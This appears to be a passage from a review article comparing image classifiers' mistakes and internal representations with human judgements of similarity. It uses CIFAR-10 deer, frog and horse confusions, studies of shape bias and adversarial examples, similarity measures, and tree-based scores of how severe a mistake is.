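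The small pictures still contain enough information to recognise the animals, since Ho-Phuoc's students labelled about 94% of the same photographs correctly. But the small size may affect people and networks differently. A person can work out that four thin dark lines under a brown blob are legs, while a network has to have learned that pattern from its training pictures. None of these experiments tested the effect of size directly, which would mean training the same network on the same deer, frogs and horses at several sizes and checking whether "horse" becomes the most common wrong label as the pictures get larger.

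### Shape in newer models

Networks that learn from text as well as pictures rely more on shape than AlexNet, VGG and ResNet-50, which date from 2012 to 2015. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that, on a new set of mixed pictures, standard networks relied mostly on texture, while networks trained with language guidance relied markedly more on shape. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested multimodal models in *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?* By changing only the wording of the question about each picture, they moved the share of shape choices from as low as 49% to as high as 72%. No model they tested came close to the 96% for people.

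More recent results come from silhouettes. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models, including 23 commercial ones, on 80 of the silhouettes that Geirhos and colleagues had shown to ten people. They also calculated each model's kappa with people. Here are some of the results:

| Observer | Silhouettes named correctly | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.49 |
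| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.32 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.45 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.33 |

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the average person, but only four of those agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another. SigLIP, which learns from pictures and text much as CLIP does, was more accurate than CLIP, but its errors were less like people's. So a model that can recognise shapes from their outlines won't necessarily fail on the same outlines as people.

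With 80 silhouettes, most accuracies have a margin of error of about 9 points, so many of the 34 models weren't clearly better than people. The kappas are uncertain too. The large gap between the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, successive versions of one model, is a reason to be cautious about any single score.

ResNet-50's result is surprising, because in earlier tests it recognised only 54% of the silhouettes. The difference probably comes from how the researchers read out its answers. Geirhos and colleagues used the labels that the network had learned from ImageNet. Athreya and Malladi instead averaged the network's representations of the silhouettes in each class, then assigned each new silhouette to the class with the closest average. The network's representations apparently contained more information about shape than it used when choosing a label. Baker and colleagues' tests also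 relied on the networks' own labels, which limits what they could conclude.

Athreya and Malladi also gave the models three grouping tasks: picking the odd colour out of three, counting the colours in a scatterplot, and picking the odd object out of three. Models that did well on one task often did poorly on another, with rank correlations between tasks of only 0.15 to 0.62. On the object task, the best model made the same choice as people 56% of the time, compared with 39% for always choosing the same position. A model that recognises outlines the way people do may therefore still group things differently.

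### Patterns that people don't see

Changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice can make a network give it a completely different label. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. To make one, a program works out how each pixel affects the score for the wrong label, then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that score. It repeats this many times while keeping the total change below a fixed limit.

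Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked whether such changes are meaningless noise or something that helps classify ordinary photographs. They changed each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly so that a network gave it a wrong label, then kept that label as if it were correct. They limited each change to 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with colour values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 colour values, that is about 0.009 each, or two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital photograph.

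In one version, they chose the new labels at random. In another, they gave each class the label of the next one in the list, so every picture labelled "deer" looked like a cat and every picture labelled "dog" looked like a deer. They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test photographs |
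|---|---|
| Normal pictures and labels | 95.3% |
| Changed pictures, random labels | 63.3% |
| Changed pictures, labels of the next class | 43.7% |

Guessing would score 10%. A person would see cats labeled as deer in the second version, so someone who learned from it should get every normal photograph wrong. The networks got 44% right because they had learned from the faint changes, which added patterns typical of the label. Those patterns must also occur in normal photographs, or they would not have helped in the test.

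Ilyas and colleagues argue that this weakness comes as much from the data as from the networks. The patterns help to predict the label, and training rewards a network for using anything that does, whether or not people can see it. Different networks trained on the same pictures tend to learn the same patterns, which would explain why a change designed to fool one network often fools others.

Some adversarial examples work differently. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran altered images in ways that fooled one network but not others, and new networks learned nothing useful from them. So some of the faint patterns that fool networks are present in the data, while others are quirks of one trained network.

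Researchers have demonstrated only this one of the four candidates on a large scale with pictures of deer, frogs and cats, but they added the patterns deliberately. Perhaps some deer photographs naturally contain faint patterns that are more common in frog photographs, and these pushed Higham and Higham's network towards "frog". None of these experiments tested that, and it would be hard to check by looking at the photographs, since people can't see the patterns.

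Networks can also ignore differences that are obvious to people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started with random noise and adjusted it until a network's representation of it matched its representation of a real photograph. They call the result a metamer, a term from colour science for two different mixtures of light that look the same. When they matched the representation at a late stage of the network, close to the final label, people often couldn't recognise the picture.

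Other networks often couldn't recognise the altered picture either. A network therefore learns to ignore some differences that have nothing to do with the task, and each network ignores partly different ones. This means two photographs of deer can be almost identical to one network but look nothing alike to people or to another network. This may partly explain why retraining Higham and Higham's network without dropout changed the order of its wrong labels. Changing the training pictures helped make metamers more recognisable, but didn't remove the difference between networks and people.

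### What can change a label, and what did

An altered picture can show that something changes a network's answer without showing that the same thing caused a particular mistake on an ordinary photograph. Xiao and colleagues searched for the most misleading backgrounds and, for 87.5% of the objects, found at least one that fooled the network. But the network got few of the original photographs wrong because of the background. Far more often the background helped, and the network needed it to get about 35% of the photographs right. If deer are like the animals in that test, a forest background may help the network label deer correctly more often than it makes the network label them as frogs.

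Bennett and Min (2020), in *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications*, started instead with mistakes on unaltered pictures. They trained six networks on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of up to about 93%, and looked for confusions that made up at least 30% of a class's errors in every network. Cats and dogs met this threshold in both directions, as did cars and trucks. Frogs mislabelled as cats also met it, but no wrong label for deer did. They argue that two-way confusions come from animals or vehicles looking alike, and that one-way confusions, such as frogs called cats, come from misleading backgrounds.

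That argument has a weakness, because Bennett and Min compared shares of each class's errors, and networks make many more errors on cats than on frogs. In Higham and Higham's test, the network mistook 68 cats for frogs and only 28 frogs for cats. But those 28 were 26% of all the errors on frogs, while the 68 were only 18% of the errors on cats. The confusion therefore runs from frog to cat when measured by shares, but from cat to frog when measured by counts. A one-way pattern like this may reflect how hard cats are to recognise, and is weak evidence about backgrounds.

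They also tested their explanation by changing pictures, which is the right approach. They took two photographs of ships that a network had labelled as airplanes, found the background areas that had most affected the answer, and blacked them out. The network then labelled both as ships. Two pictures can't show how common the problem is, and neither showed an animal.

A researcher could run the same test on the deer that the network called frogs, replacing only the background and counting how many the network then labelled correctly. Doing the same to deer that it had labelled correctly from the start would show how often the editing itself changes the label. If most of the first group changed to "deer" and few of the second group changed, the background would be a likely cause of the mistakes. Higham and Higham's test produced only 39 photographs of deer labelled as frogs, so the researcher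 would probably need to train the network several times to collect enough.

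## Human similarity judgements compared with learned representations

Confusions are an indirect measure of similarity because they also depend on response bias and the available labels. Researchers can instead ask people which animals seem alike and compare the answers with a network's internal representations. This works even for pictures that the network labels correctly.

### Measuring likeness inside a network

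A network represents each picture as a list of numbers. One way to compare two lists is the dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. Another is the cosine, which divides the dot product by the length of each list (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers):

cosine of *a* and *b* = (a_1·b_1 + a_2·b_2 + ...) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

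If we draw the lists as arrows, the cosine depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose a tiny network represents each picture with two numbers. The first is high when the picture shows long legs, and the second is high when it contains a lot of green. (Real networks use hundreds or thousands of numbers, and few have such a clear meaning.) A picture of a deer gets (2, 3), a horse (3, 1) and a frog (0, 2).

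| Pair | Dot product | Cosine | Cosine after halving the second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer and horse | 9 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Deer and frog | 6 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Horse and frog | 2 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The deer is most like the horse by the dot product, but most like the frog by the cosine. The frog's numbers are small, which lowers its dot products but doesn't affect its cosines. In the last column, where green counts for less, the cosine also pairs the deer with the horse.

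How similar two images are to a network depends on the measure used and on how much weight each number in the network's representation gets. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that cosine similarity nearly always matched people's choices at least as well as the dot product.

### Asking people what looks alike

The most direct method is to show people two pictures and ask them to rate how similar they are from 0 to 10. But one person's 7 may be another's 5. In some experiments, people instead arrange pictures on a screen so that similar ones are close together.

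In the odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and pick the one least like the other two, without rating similarity numerically. Given a deer, a horse and a frog, most people would presumably pick the frog, which makes the deer and the horse the closest pair. For a network, researchers find the pair with the highest similarity and take the remaining picture as its choice. The tiny network's odd one out is the horse when similarity is measured by the cosine.

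The third picture also provides context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together as food when the third item is a table. If the third item is wine, people may pair the milk with the wine instead. Tversky had described such context effects, and a large experiment can average over them by showing each object with many others.

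The largest collection of such choices uses THINGS, a set of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Random guessing would match people's choices on a third of the triplets. No network can reach 100%, because people disagree. They mostly agree about a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not about a knife, a table and a candelabra. The researchers who collected the choices used 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets to estimate that even a perfect model of people's preferences would match only about 67% of individual answers.

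### Animal photographs, before and after reweighting

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, compared four ImageNet classifiers with people on six sets of 120 photographs, including one set of animals. Ten people rated the similarity of each of the 7,140 possible pairs of animal photographs. *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations* (2016), which first described the animal experiment, reports that 209 people took part.

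VGG came closest to the human ratings. Its dot products explained 58% of the variance for animals, meaning 58% of the variation in ratings from one pair to another. Peterson and his co-authors then gave each of the network's numbers a weight:

similarity of *i* and *j* = sum of w_k·f_ik·f_jk over all positions *k*

Here f_ik is the *k*th number for picture *i*, and w_k is its weight. (Halving the green number for every animal in the tiny network is the same as giving it a weight of one quarter in the dot product.) They chose the weights that best predicted people's ratings, with a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, VGG's 4,096 numbers could have fitted accidents in the data. Here are the results for four of the six sets:

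| Photographs | Original features | Reweighted, new pairs | Reweighted, new pictures | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The "new pictures" column is the fairer test of reweighting, because in the column before it the pairs were new but their pictures could have appeared in pairs used to set the weights. For new pictures of animals, reweighting still raised the explained variance from 58% to 74%.

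The original features also missed some of the groups that people see. Human ratings sorted the animals into clear clusters arranged in a sensible family tree, but the network's similarities produced neither. When the researchers used the original features to sort new animal photographs into three groups, primates were grouped with four-legged animals, and small land animals with sea animals, but reweighting the features separated them. In a further experiment with 2,880 people and all six kinds of picture, people learned groups based on the reweighted features more easily than groups based on the original ones.

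VGG's features grouped small land animals with sea animals. Reweighting the features corrected this without adding new ones, so VGG already had most of the information it needed. The people giving similarity ratings compared animals only with other animals, whereas VGG had learned to separate 1,000 classes of all kinds, so it makes sense that different features would matter for the two tasks.

But the weights that worked for animals did not work for every category. Weights fitted to ratings of fruit explained only 14% of the variance in ratings of animals, much less than the original features did. No single set of weights seems to make a network's features humanlike for every purpose.

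A classifier's confusions may also reflect human similarity judgements less well than its internal representation does. In AlexNet, agreement with people increased from layer to layer up to the last layer before the labels, then fell when the researchers used the label probabilities or the labels themselves.

### Predicting people's labels from a network's features

Similarity ratings don't show directly how people will label a picture. Psychologists have two main theories of how people use similarity to choose a label. In a prototype model, people compare a new animal with the average deer, the average horse and so on. In an exemplar model, they compare it with every deer and horse they remember and add up the similarities for each category. *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks and cognitive models* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) fitted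 both kinds of model to the human labels in CIFAR-10H.

Both models assume, as Shepard did, that similarity falls exponentially with distance. A version of Luce's choice rule then gives the probability of each label:

probability of label *i* = S_i^γ / (sum of S_k^γ over all ten labels)

S_i is the picture's similarity to class *i*, and γ sets how strongly the choice favours the most similar class. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.6 to deer, 0.3 to horse, and almost none to anything else. The model predicts that 67% of people will choose deer if γ is 1, and 89% if γ is 3.

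The team tried five descriptions of each photograph: the raw pixels, a hand-designed summary of local edges called HOG, and features from three networks. AlexNet and DenseNet were trained on CIFAR-10 labels, while BiGAN was trained to generate pictures without labels. The features from AlexNet and DenseNet predicted people's labels well, and the other three descriptions did poorly. The choice of description mattered much more than whether the model used prototypes or exemplars.

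Like BiGAN, Kataoka and colleagues' contrastive network learned without labels, but its confusions broadly resembled people's. BiGAN's failure therefore doesn't prove that a network needs labels to make similar confusions.

Reweighting helped here too. The best prototype models weighted the features to fit people's answers. They predicted people's labels better than DenseNet's own probabilities did, mainly on pictures that people disagreed about, and the best one improved second-best accuracy by about 3%. In the 2019 version of the study, Battleday and colleagues reported that a prototype model without these weights did worse than the networks' own probabilities.

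Battleday and colleagues found from human labels that the pairs people confused most were dogs and cats, horses and deer, and automobiles and trucks. Their AlexNet was 82% accurate, about the same as Higham and Higham's network, and its features predicted the human labels fairly well after reweighting. It is therefore plausible that Higham and Higham's network represented deer and horses as similar even though it didn't confuse them especially often. But the fit covered all ten classes together, so it doesn't show how well the model predicted the labels for deer.

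The success of simple prototype models was surprising because earlier experiments with artificial shapes had mostly favoured exemplar models. Exemplar models allow a boundary of any shape between two categories, while simple prototype models allow only a flat one. In simulations, Battleday and colleagues found that this limit mattered for complex categories described by a few features, but made little difference with many features and enough examples. There are more ways to separate two classes with a flat boundary when hundreds of features are available.

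Prototypes may also do well because of how classifiers are trained. A classifier's final step, like a prototype model, draws flat boundaries, so training pushes each class into a region that such a boundary can separate. Prototypes should then do well however people categorize images. But they also matched exemplars on raw pixels and HOG, neither of which was trained to suit flat boundaries. The 2019 version concluded that prototypes outperform exemplars, while the published version concludes only that they do about equally well.

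### What improves agreement with people

Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) tested a wide range of networks on THINGS, using 1.46 million choices from 5,301 people. A network's accuracy on ImageNet was almost uncorrelated with its agreement with people (the correlation was 0.099). Larger networks agreed with people no better than smaller ones did. Networks with different designs but the same kind of training got similar scores.

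Copies of ResNet-50 differed substantially in how well they matched human similarity judgements, depending on the training objective, meaning what the training procedure rewards. Among networks trained without labels, those that learned to push different pictures apart matched human judgements better than some that only learned to bring versions of the same picture together, although the latter were more accurate on ImageNet.

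Training data mattered too. Networks trained on pictures paired with text, or on JFT-3B, a very large private Google collection, generally agreed better with people than networks trained on ImageNet did. Larger training sets had also brought networks' errors closer to people's in the 2021 comparison using altered pictures.

The team then fitted a linear transformation to people's choices and tested it on objects left out of the fitting. This transformation can mix a network's numbers as well as reweight them. The best networks reached 60% to 61.5%, while VICE, a statistical model fitted directly to people's choices without using any pictures, reached about 64%. The networks trained with text used between 400 million and 6.6 billion pictures and still got similar scores, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data alone would close the gap.

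On triplets in which people paired two pictures because of an animal-related property, networks trained on ImageNet did clearly worst with their original features. A linear transformation could still recover the main animal-related properties from most networks. As with VGG and the animal photographs, the features contained the information, but it had too little influence on similarity.

### Training networks towards human similarity

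*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) found in early experiments that transforming a network's features to match human choices too closely can make them less useful for other tasks.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, largely avoided that trade-off. They started with SigLIP, a network trained on pictures and text, and fitted a linear transformation using a larger set of 4.7 million human choices. They used VICE to estimate how people's choices would split on each triplet, and fitted the transformation to those probabilities instead of single answers. This raised SigLIP's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%.

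The adjusted SigLIP then acted as a teacher, supplying probabilities for ten million triplets of ImageNet pictures, far more than people could have judged. The team trained other networks to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights. The networks' accuracy on THINGS rose by 21% to 74% of its starting value.

To see which kinds of similarity had improved, the team collected new choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets contained things from three different categories, fine triplets contained three things from the same category, and boundary triplets contained two things from one category and one from another.

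| Triplets | Networks before | Networks after | One person against the majority of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

On coarse triplets, the retrained networks matched the majority answer more often than individual people did. The task scores answers against the majority, and any one person will sometimes disagree with it, so a higher score doesn't mean the networks judge similarity in a more human way than people do.

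The networks' uncertainty also became more humanlike after the training. A network is uncertain about a triplet when its three similarities are nearly equal, and we would expect people to take longer over such close choices. For coarse triplets, the correlation between the networks' uncertainty and people's response times rose from below 0.2 before the training to about 0.5 afterwards.

The paper argues that ordinary networks capture similarity between closely related things, such as dog breeds, but fail on broader relationships. The coarse results support the claim about broader relationships. The claim about closely related things is less clear, because most of the networks initially scored only 46% to 58% on fine triplets, well below people's 66%.

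The change is clearest for lizards. One of the original networks represented them much like certain plants and fruits, which shared their texture, colour or background. After the training, lizards were closer to other animals. This is the best direct evidence so far that a network can place an animal near something unrelated for reasons like those suggested for deer and frogs.

This training brought pictures from the same broad category closer together, but frogs, deer and horses are all animals, so it wouldn't necessarily make a network mistake deer for horses instead of frogs. It might stop a network from confusing a lizard with a fruit, yet leave it just as likely to mistake a deer for a frog. The tests after training measured accuracy, not which animals the networks confused.

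The retrained networks were more accurate on other tasks. With only one labelled example per class, they did better in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. They also did better when the test pictures came from different subtypes than the training pictures. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks often misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

### Looks and meanings

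People may have judged deer and horses similar because both are hoofed mammals, not because they look alike. If so, a network's similarity scores might differ from people's judgements because the scores reflect appearance.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* by looking for the properties behind each set of choices. They calculated VGG-16's odd-one-out choices for 20 million triplets and found 70 properties, or dimensions, that could reproduce those choices. They did the same for people's choices and found 68. Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, then judged whether each was visual, semantic (about what kind of thing an object is) or a mixture.

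The dimensions underlying people's similarity judgements were mostly semantic, such as being food or an animal. More of the network's dimensions were visual, such as being round, green or stringy, or combined visual and semantic properties. Four other networks also leaned towards visual properties, though this tendency was weaker in CLIP, which learned from text as well as pictures.

Even dimensions that seemed to match differed somewhat. The network's closest counterpart to the animal dimension found in human judgements gave low values to some animals but high values to natural objects, cages and mesh. Perhaps the network had learned that animals often appear behind wire or among branches, though that is only a guess.

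Mahner and colleagues also found many triplets on which people and the network made the same choice using different dimensions. The tiny network could do this by pairing a deer with a horse because both stood on brown earth. Its choice would match people's, but would stop matching if the horse stood on grass.

Other evidence suggests that people's judgements rely heavily on categories. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, the last layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 explained similarity judgements better than most models built from descriptions of visual features, but did not outperform models built from the categories that people assigned to the objects. Odd-one-out choices are therefore an imperfect standard for testing whether a classifier confuses animals that look alike, unless the instructions ask people to judge by appearance.

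*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) tells people which aspect to compare when they judge similarity. Vision-language models can take the same instruction, but without special training their answers differed substantially from people's.

Other results also show that models that take in pictures as well as text don't automatically judge similarity as people do. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on their three kinds of triplet. Both roughly matched or slightly beat the better ordinary vision networks, but did clearly worse than the networks trained to match human similarity judgements. *Aligned Machine* (2026) tested models that turn text or pictures into lists of numbers for comparison. Text-only models agreed with people's comparative judgements 57% to 69% of the time, and multimodal ones only 52% to 57%.

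### Different representations, same errors

Researchers often treat a humanlike pattern of errors as evidence of humanlike representations. The tiny network shows why that doesn't follow.

A classifier's final step computes scores as weighted sums of the numbers in the representation. Suppose we halve the second number for every picture and double every weight the final step gives it. The two changes cancel, so every picture gets the same probabilities as before and the network makes the same errors. But the odd one out by cosine similarity is now the frog instead of the horse.

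A network's confusions can also change while its representations stay the same. Suppose the score for "horse" is the first number in a representation and the score for "frog" is the second. A deer represented as (2, 3) scores 2 for horse and 3 for frog, so if "deer" scores lower than both, the network classifies it as a frog. If we double the weight on the first number, the horse score rises to 4 and the network classifies the same deer as a horse.

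Confusions still give some information about a network's representations, because two pictures with identical representations must get the same label. If a network often labels deer as frogs, its final step has failed to separate many deer from frogs. But we can't tell from the errors alone whether the representations of deer and frogs have a high cosine similarity, or how a different final step would have divided them. For example, ResNet-50 recognised far more silhouettes when Athreya and Malladi compared its representations than when researchers used its labels.

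### A skull drawn in two ways

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a more striking example of good output from disordered internal representations. It compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture.

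The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of variations. None of them set out to make a skull. The team trained the second network in the usual way until it reproduced the skull almost perfectly.

The two networks were very different inside. The Picbreeder network built both halves of the face from the same symmetrical patterns, and separate parts of it corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight could open the mouth wider or make the skull wink. The trained network built the skull from a patchwork of irregular patterns and produced its symmetry only at the last step. Changing one of its weights distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

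Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation fractured because it splits one idea, such as symmetry, into several disconnected pieces, and entangled because it mixes things that should be separate. They suspect that large models have the same problem, which could make the models worse at unfamiliar cases.

That extension is a hypothesis, because each network in the experiment draws one picture and classifies nothing, and the tidy network came from years of human selection. By contrast, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers trained on artificial sequences tend to represent independent parts separately. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) responds to Kumar and colleagues' concern by adding a training penalty intended to make internal patterns more regular.

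The skull example shows only that two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still work very differently inside. So even a classifier whose confusions matched people's exactly might not represent deer, horses and frogs the way people do.

### Do large networks converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises as the idea that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world. If they do, large networks may not show the disorder found in Kumar and colleagues' small one.

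*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The dimensions that the networks shared were also the ones that best matched human brain scans. Keeping only the most widely shared dimensions, fewer than ten per network, hardly changed each network's similarity to the brain. *MAME*, which studies how people perceive pictures that a network represents alike, found good agreement on high-level features but not on low-level ones, and suggests that this kind of convergence might explain the agreement.

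The strength of the convergence depends on how researchers measure it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for shared representations overwhelming, but notes that better performance goes with greater similarity on only one measure, the overlap between each item's nearest neighbours in two networks.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks larger can by itself raise their similarity scores. After they corrected for the similarity expected by chance, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks still matched in which items were near each other, but not in the distances between them. For example, two networks might both place horses and cows nearest to deer but differ in how close they are and in where deer lie relative to trucks.

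That fits part of what Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2025. Networks trained in different ways had quite different overall structures at first and became much more alike after training towards human similarity judgements. If ordinary training had already led them all to a human arrangement, the extra training would have changed little.

Nearest neighbours matter most for the deer, and networks could converge on these without agreeing with people. Geirhos and colleagues had already found that networks' errors resembled one another's far more than they resembled people's. If several networks all had frogs among the nearest neighbours of deer, they would count as converging even though most people would choose horses.

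## Ranking mistakes by severity, and expert audits of them

Confusion tables and similarity judgements describe whole classes or averages over many pictures, so they can't show whether a particular mistake was reasonable. To judge individual mistakes, researchers have tried computing a score from the true and predicted labels, and having people, sometimes experts, look at the picture.

### Climbing a category tree

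The usual score relies on a tree of categories. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database of English words in which deer comes under hoofed mammal, hoofed mammal under mammal, and so on upwards. To score a mistake, we find the lowest category that contains both labels and take its height, which is the number of steps from there down to the furthest label below it. Researchers call this the severity of the mistake. With a simplified tree for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the scores for a deer are:

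| Wrong label | Lowest category containing both | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| horse | hoofed mammal | 1 |
| cat, dog | mammal | 2 |
| frog, bird | vertebrate | 3 |
| airplane, automobile, ship, truck | thing | 4 |

Higham and Higham's better network mislabelled 177 deer, with an average severity of 2.5, compared with 3.0 for wrong labels picked at random. The whole advantage comes from avoiding vehicle labels. Among the 151 deer that the network labelled as other animals, the average severity is 2.26, compared with 2.2 for wrong animal labels picked at random.

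The scores also depend on whose tree we use. Biologists' main ranks (family, order, class and so on) don't include a group for hoofed mammals. Deer belong to the even-toed order and horses to the odd-toed one, so the lowest rank they share is the class of mammals, which is also the lowest rank deer share with cats. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) counts the ranks from the true label up to the first one it shares with the model's answer. If the true label is a frog, naming the wrong family of frog scores 1 and naming a mouse scores 3. By that count, calling a deer a horse is as bad as calling it a cat.

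Biological trees also don't always place animals that look alike close together. A dolphin looks like a shark, but it is a mammal, so any biological tree puts it nearer to a deer. A deer is even more closely related to a dolphin than to a horse, because whales and dolphins descend from early even-toed hoofed mammals. A slow-worm is a legless lizard, but most people who met one would call it a snake.

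Networks can also group animals that are far apart in the tree. *Semantic Depth Matters* (2025) used networks' weights to estimate which classes they treat as similar, and found toucans close to green mambas, a kind of snake. It attributes this to their green markings and similar surroundings. The paper based this explanation on the pictures and didn't test it, but people have suggested the same one for deer and frogs.

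### Do trees say anything about looks?

Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010), in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, compared classifiers' mistakes with WordNet, using nine million ImageNet pictures in 10,184 categories. Their classifiers were not neural networks, and the best got only 6.4% of the pictures right.

In a confusion table of the 7,404 most specific categories, arranged in WordNet's order to put related categories side by side, the mistakes formed blocks along the diagonal. Animals were mostly mistaken for other animals, and manufactured things for other manufactured things. The large blocks contained smaller ones. Faint stripes away from the diagonal showed that some categories far apart in WordNet were also confused.

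Accuracy was also lower on sets of categories that were closer together in the tree. Deng and colleagues measured this closeness by the average height at which a set's categories met. The hardest set was 134 kinds of fungus, and accuracy on 200 randomly chosen categories was more than three times as high. They noted exceptions, such as tuna, which WordNet lists as both a fish and a food, in distant branches.

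They then used the tree to choose answers. Instead of the most probable label, the classifier gives the label with the lowest expected severity:

expected severity of answering *i* = sum of (severity of *i* when the truth is *j* × probability of *j*), over all labels *j*

Suppose a network gives a picture 40% frog, 30% deer, 25% horse and 5% cat. If it answers "frog", there is a 60% chance that the animal is a mammal, three steps up, so the expected severity is 0.6 × 3, or 1.8. For "deer" it is 0.4 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 2, or 1.55, and for "horse" it is 1.6. The rule therefore gives "deer", although "frog" is the most probable label. In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, the label for a whipsnake changed from "sundial" to "ribbon snake", which is still wrong but much more useful.

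*No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* proves that the rule never changes the top prediction when one label has more than half the probability, whatever the shape of the tree. Modern networks often give one label that much probability, so the rule mostly reorders the labels ranked below it.

### Fewer mistakes, but no milder

The ImageNet competition once ranked its entries by a tree-based score too. The organisers dropped this score because it put the entries in the same order as plain accuracy. The match is unsurprising because the score averaged over all pictures and counted each correct answer as zero.

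In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto and colleagues averaged severity over the mistakes alone. They compared well-known ImageNet networks from successive years and found that the error rate had fallen dramatically, while the average severity of mistakes had hardly changed. The number of absurd answers had fallen only in proportion to the number of mistakes.

They blamed this partly on ordinary training, and their two tree-based methods are meant as remedies. The first splits the probability of a label into a chain of decisions:

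P(deer) = P(vertebrate) × P(mammal, if vertebrate) × P(hoofed, if mammal) × P(deer, if hoofed)

The ordinary penalty, −ln P(deer), is the sum of the penalties for these four decisions. The new method gives each penalty a weight that shrinks exponentially down the tree, so it penalises mixing up deer and horses much less than failing to recognise a mammal.

The second remedy is a soft label in which each class gets a share proportional to e^(−β × severity / height of the tree), where β sets how sharply the shares fall as severity rises. With the CIFAR-10 tree above and a β of 4, the target for a deer photograph would be about 55% deer, 20% horse, 7% each for cat and dog, 3% each for frog and bird, and 1% for each vehicle. The formula has the same exponential form as Shepard's curve, but it uses distance in a tree instead of distance in people's minds.

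Each method can be mild or strong. These are the results on a large part of ImageNet with 608 classes and a tree 13 steps high:

| Training | Wrong labels | Average severity of a mistake | Average over all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| Weighted chain, mild | 32.3% | 6.87 | 2.22 |
| Weighted chain, strong | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| Soft labels, mild | 31.7% | 6.98 | 2.21 |
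| Soft labels, strong | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 |

The strong settings made the average mistake about 5% less severe, but caused so many more mistakes that the total severity went up. The mild settings changed almost nothing here, but on photographs of 1,010 species of plants and animals they lowered the average severity from 2.43 to about 2.34 with no loss of accuracy.

When the researchers trained with a randomly shuffled tree, mistakes were far more severe, as measured on that shuffled tree. A network apparently can't learn just any set of relationships, so the real tree must match something visible in the pictures. *Not just a matter of semantics* (2018) also found that classes with related meanings tend to look alike, and that this link disappears when the classes are shuffled.

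### An average that extra mistakes can improve

*No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* counted the mistakes at each level of severity and found that networks trained by the two methods made about as many severe mistakes as ordinary networks. They had mostly added mild mistakes, which lowered the average severity.

Higham and Higham's two networks happen to show the same thing. Here are their deer again, scored with the CIFAR-10 tree:

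| | With dropout | Without dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes of severity 1 or 2 | 79 | 112 |
| Mistakes of severity 3 or 4 | 98 | 93 |
| Average severity of a mistake | 2.51 | 2.38 |
| Average over all 1,000 deer | 0.45 | 0.49 |

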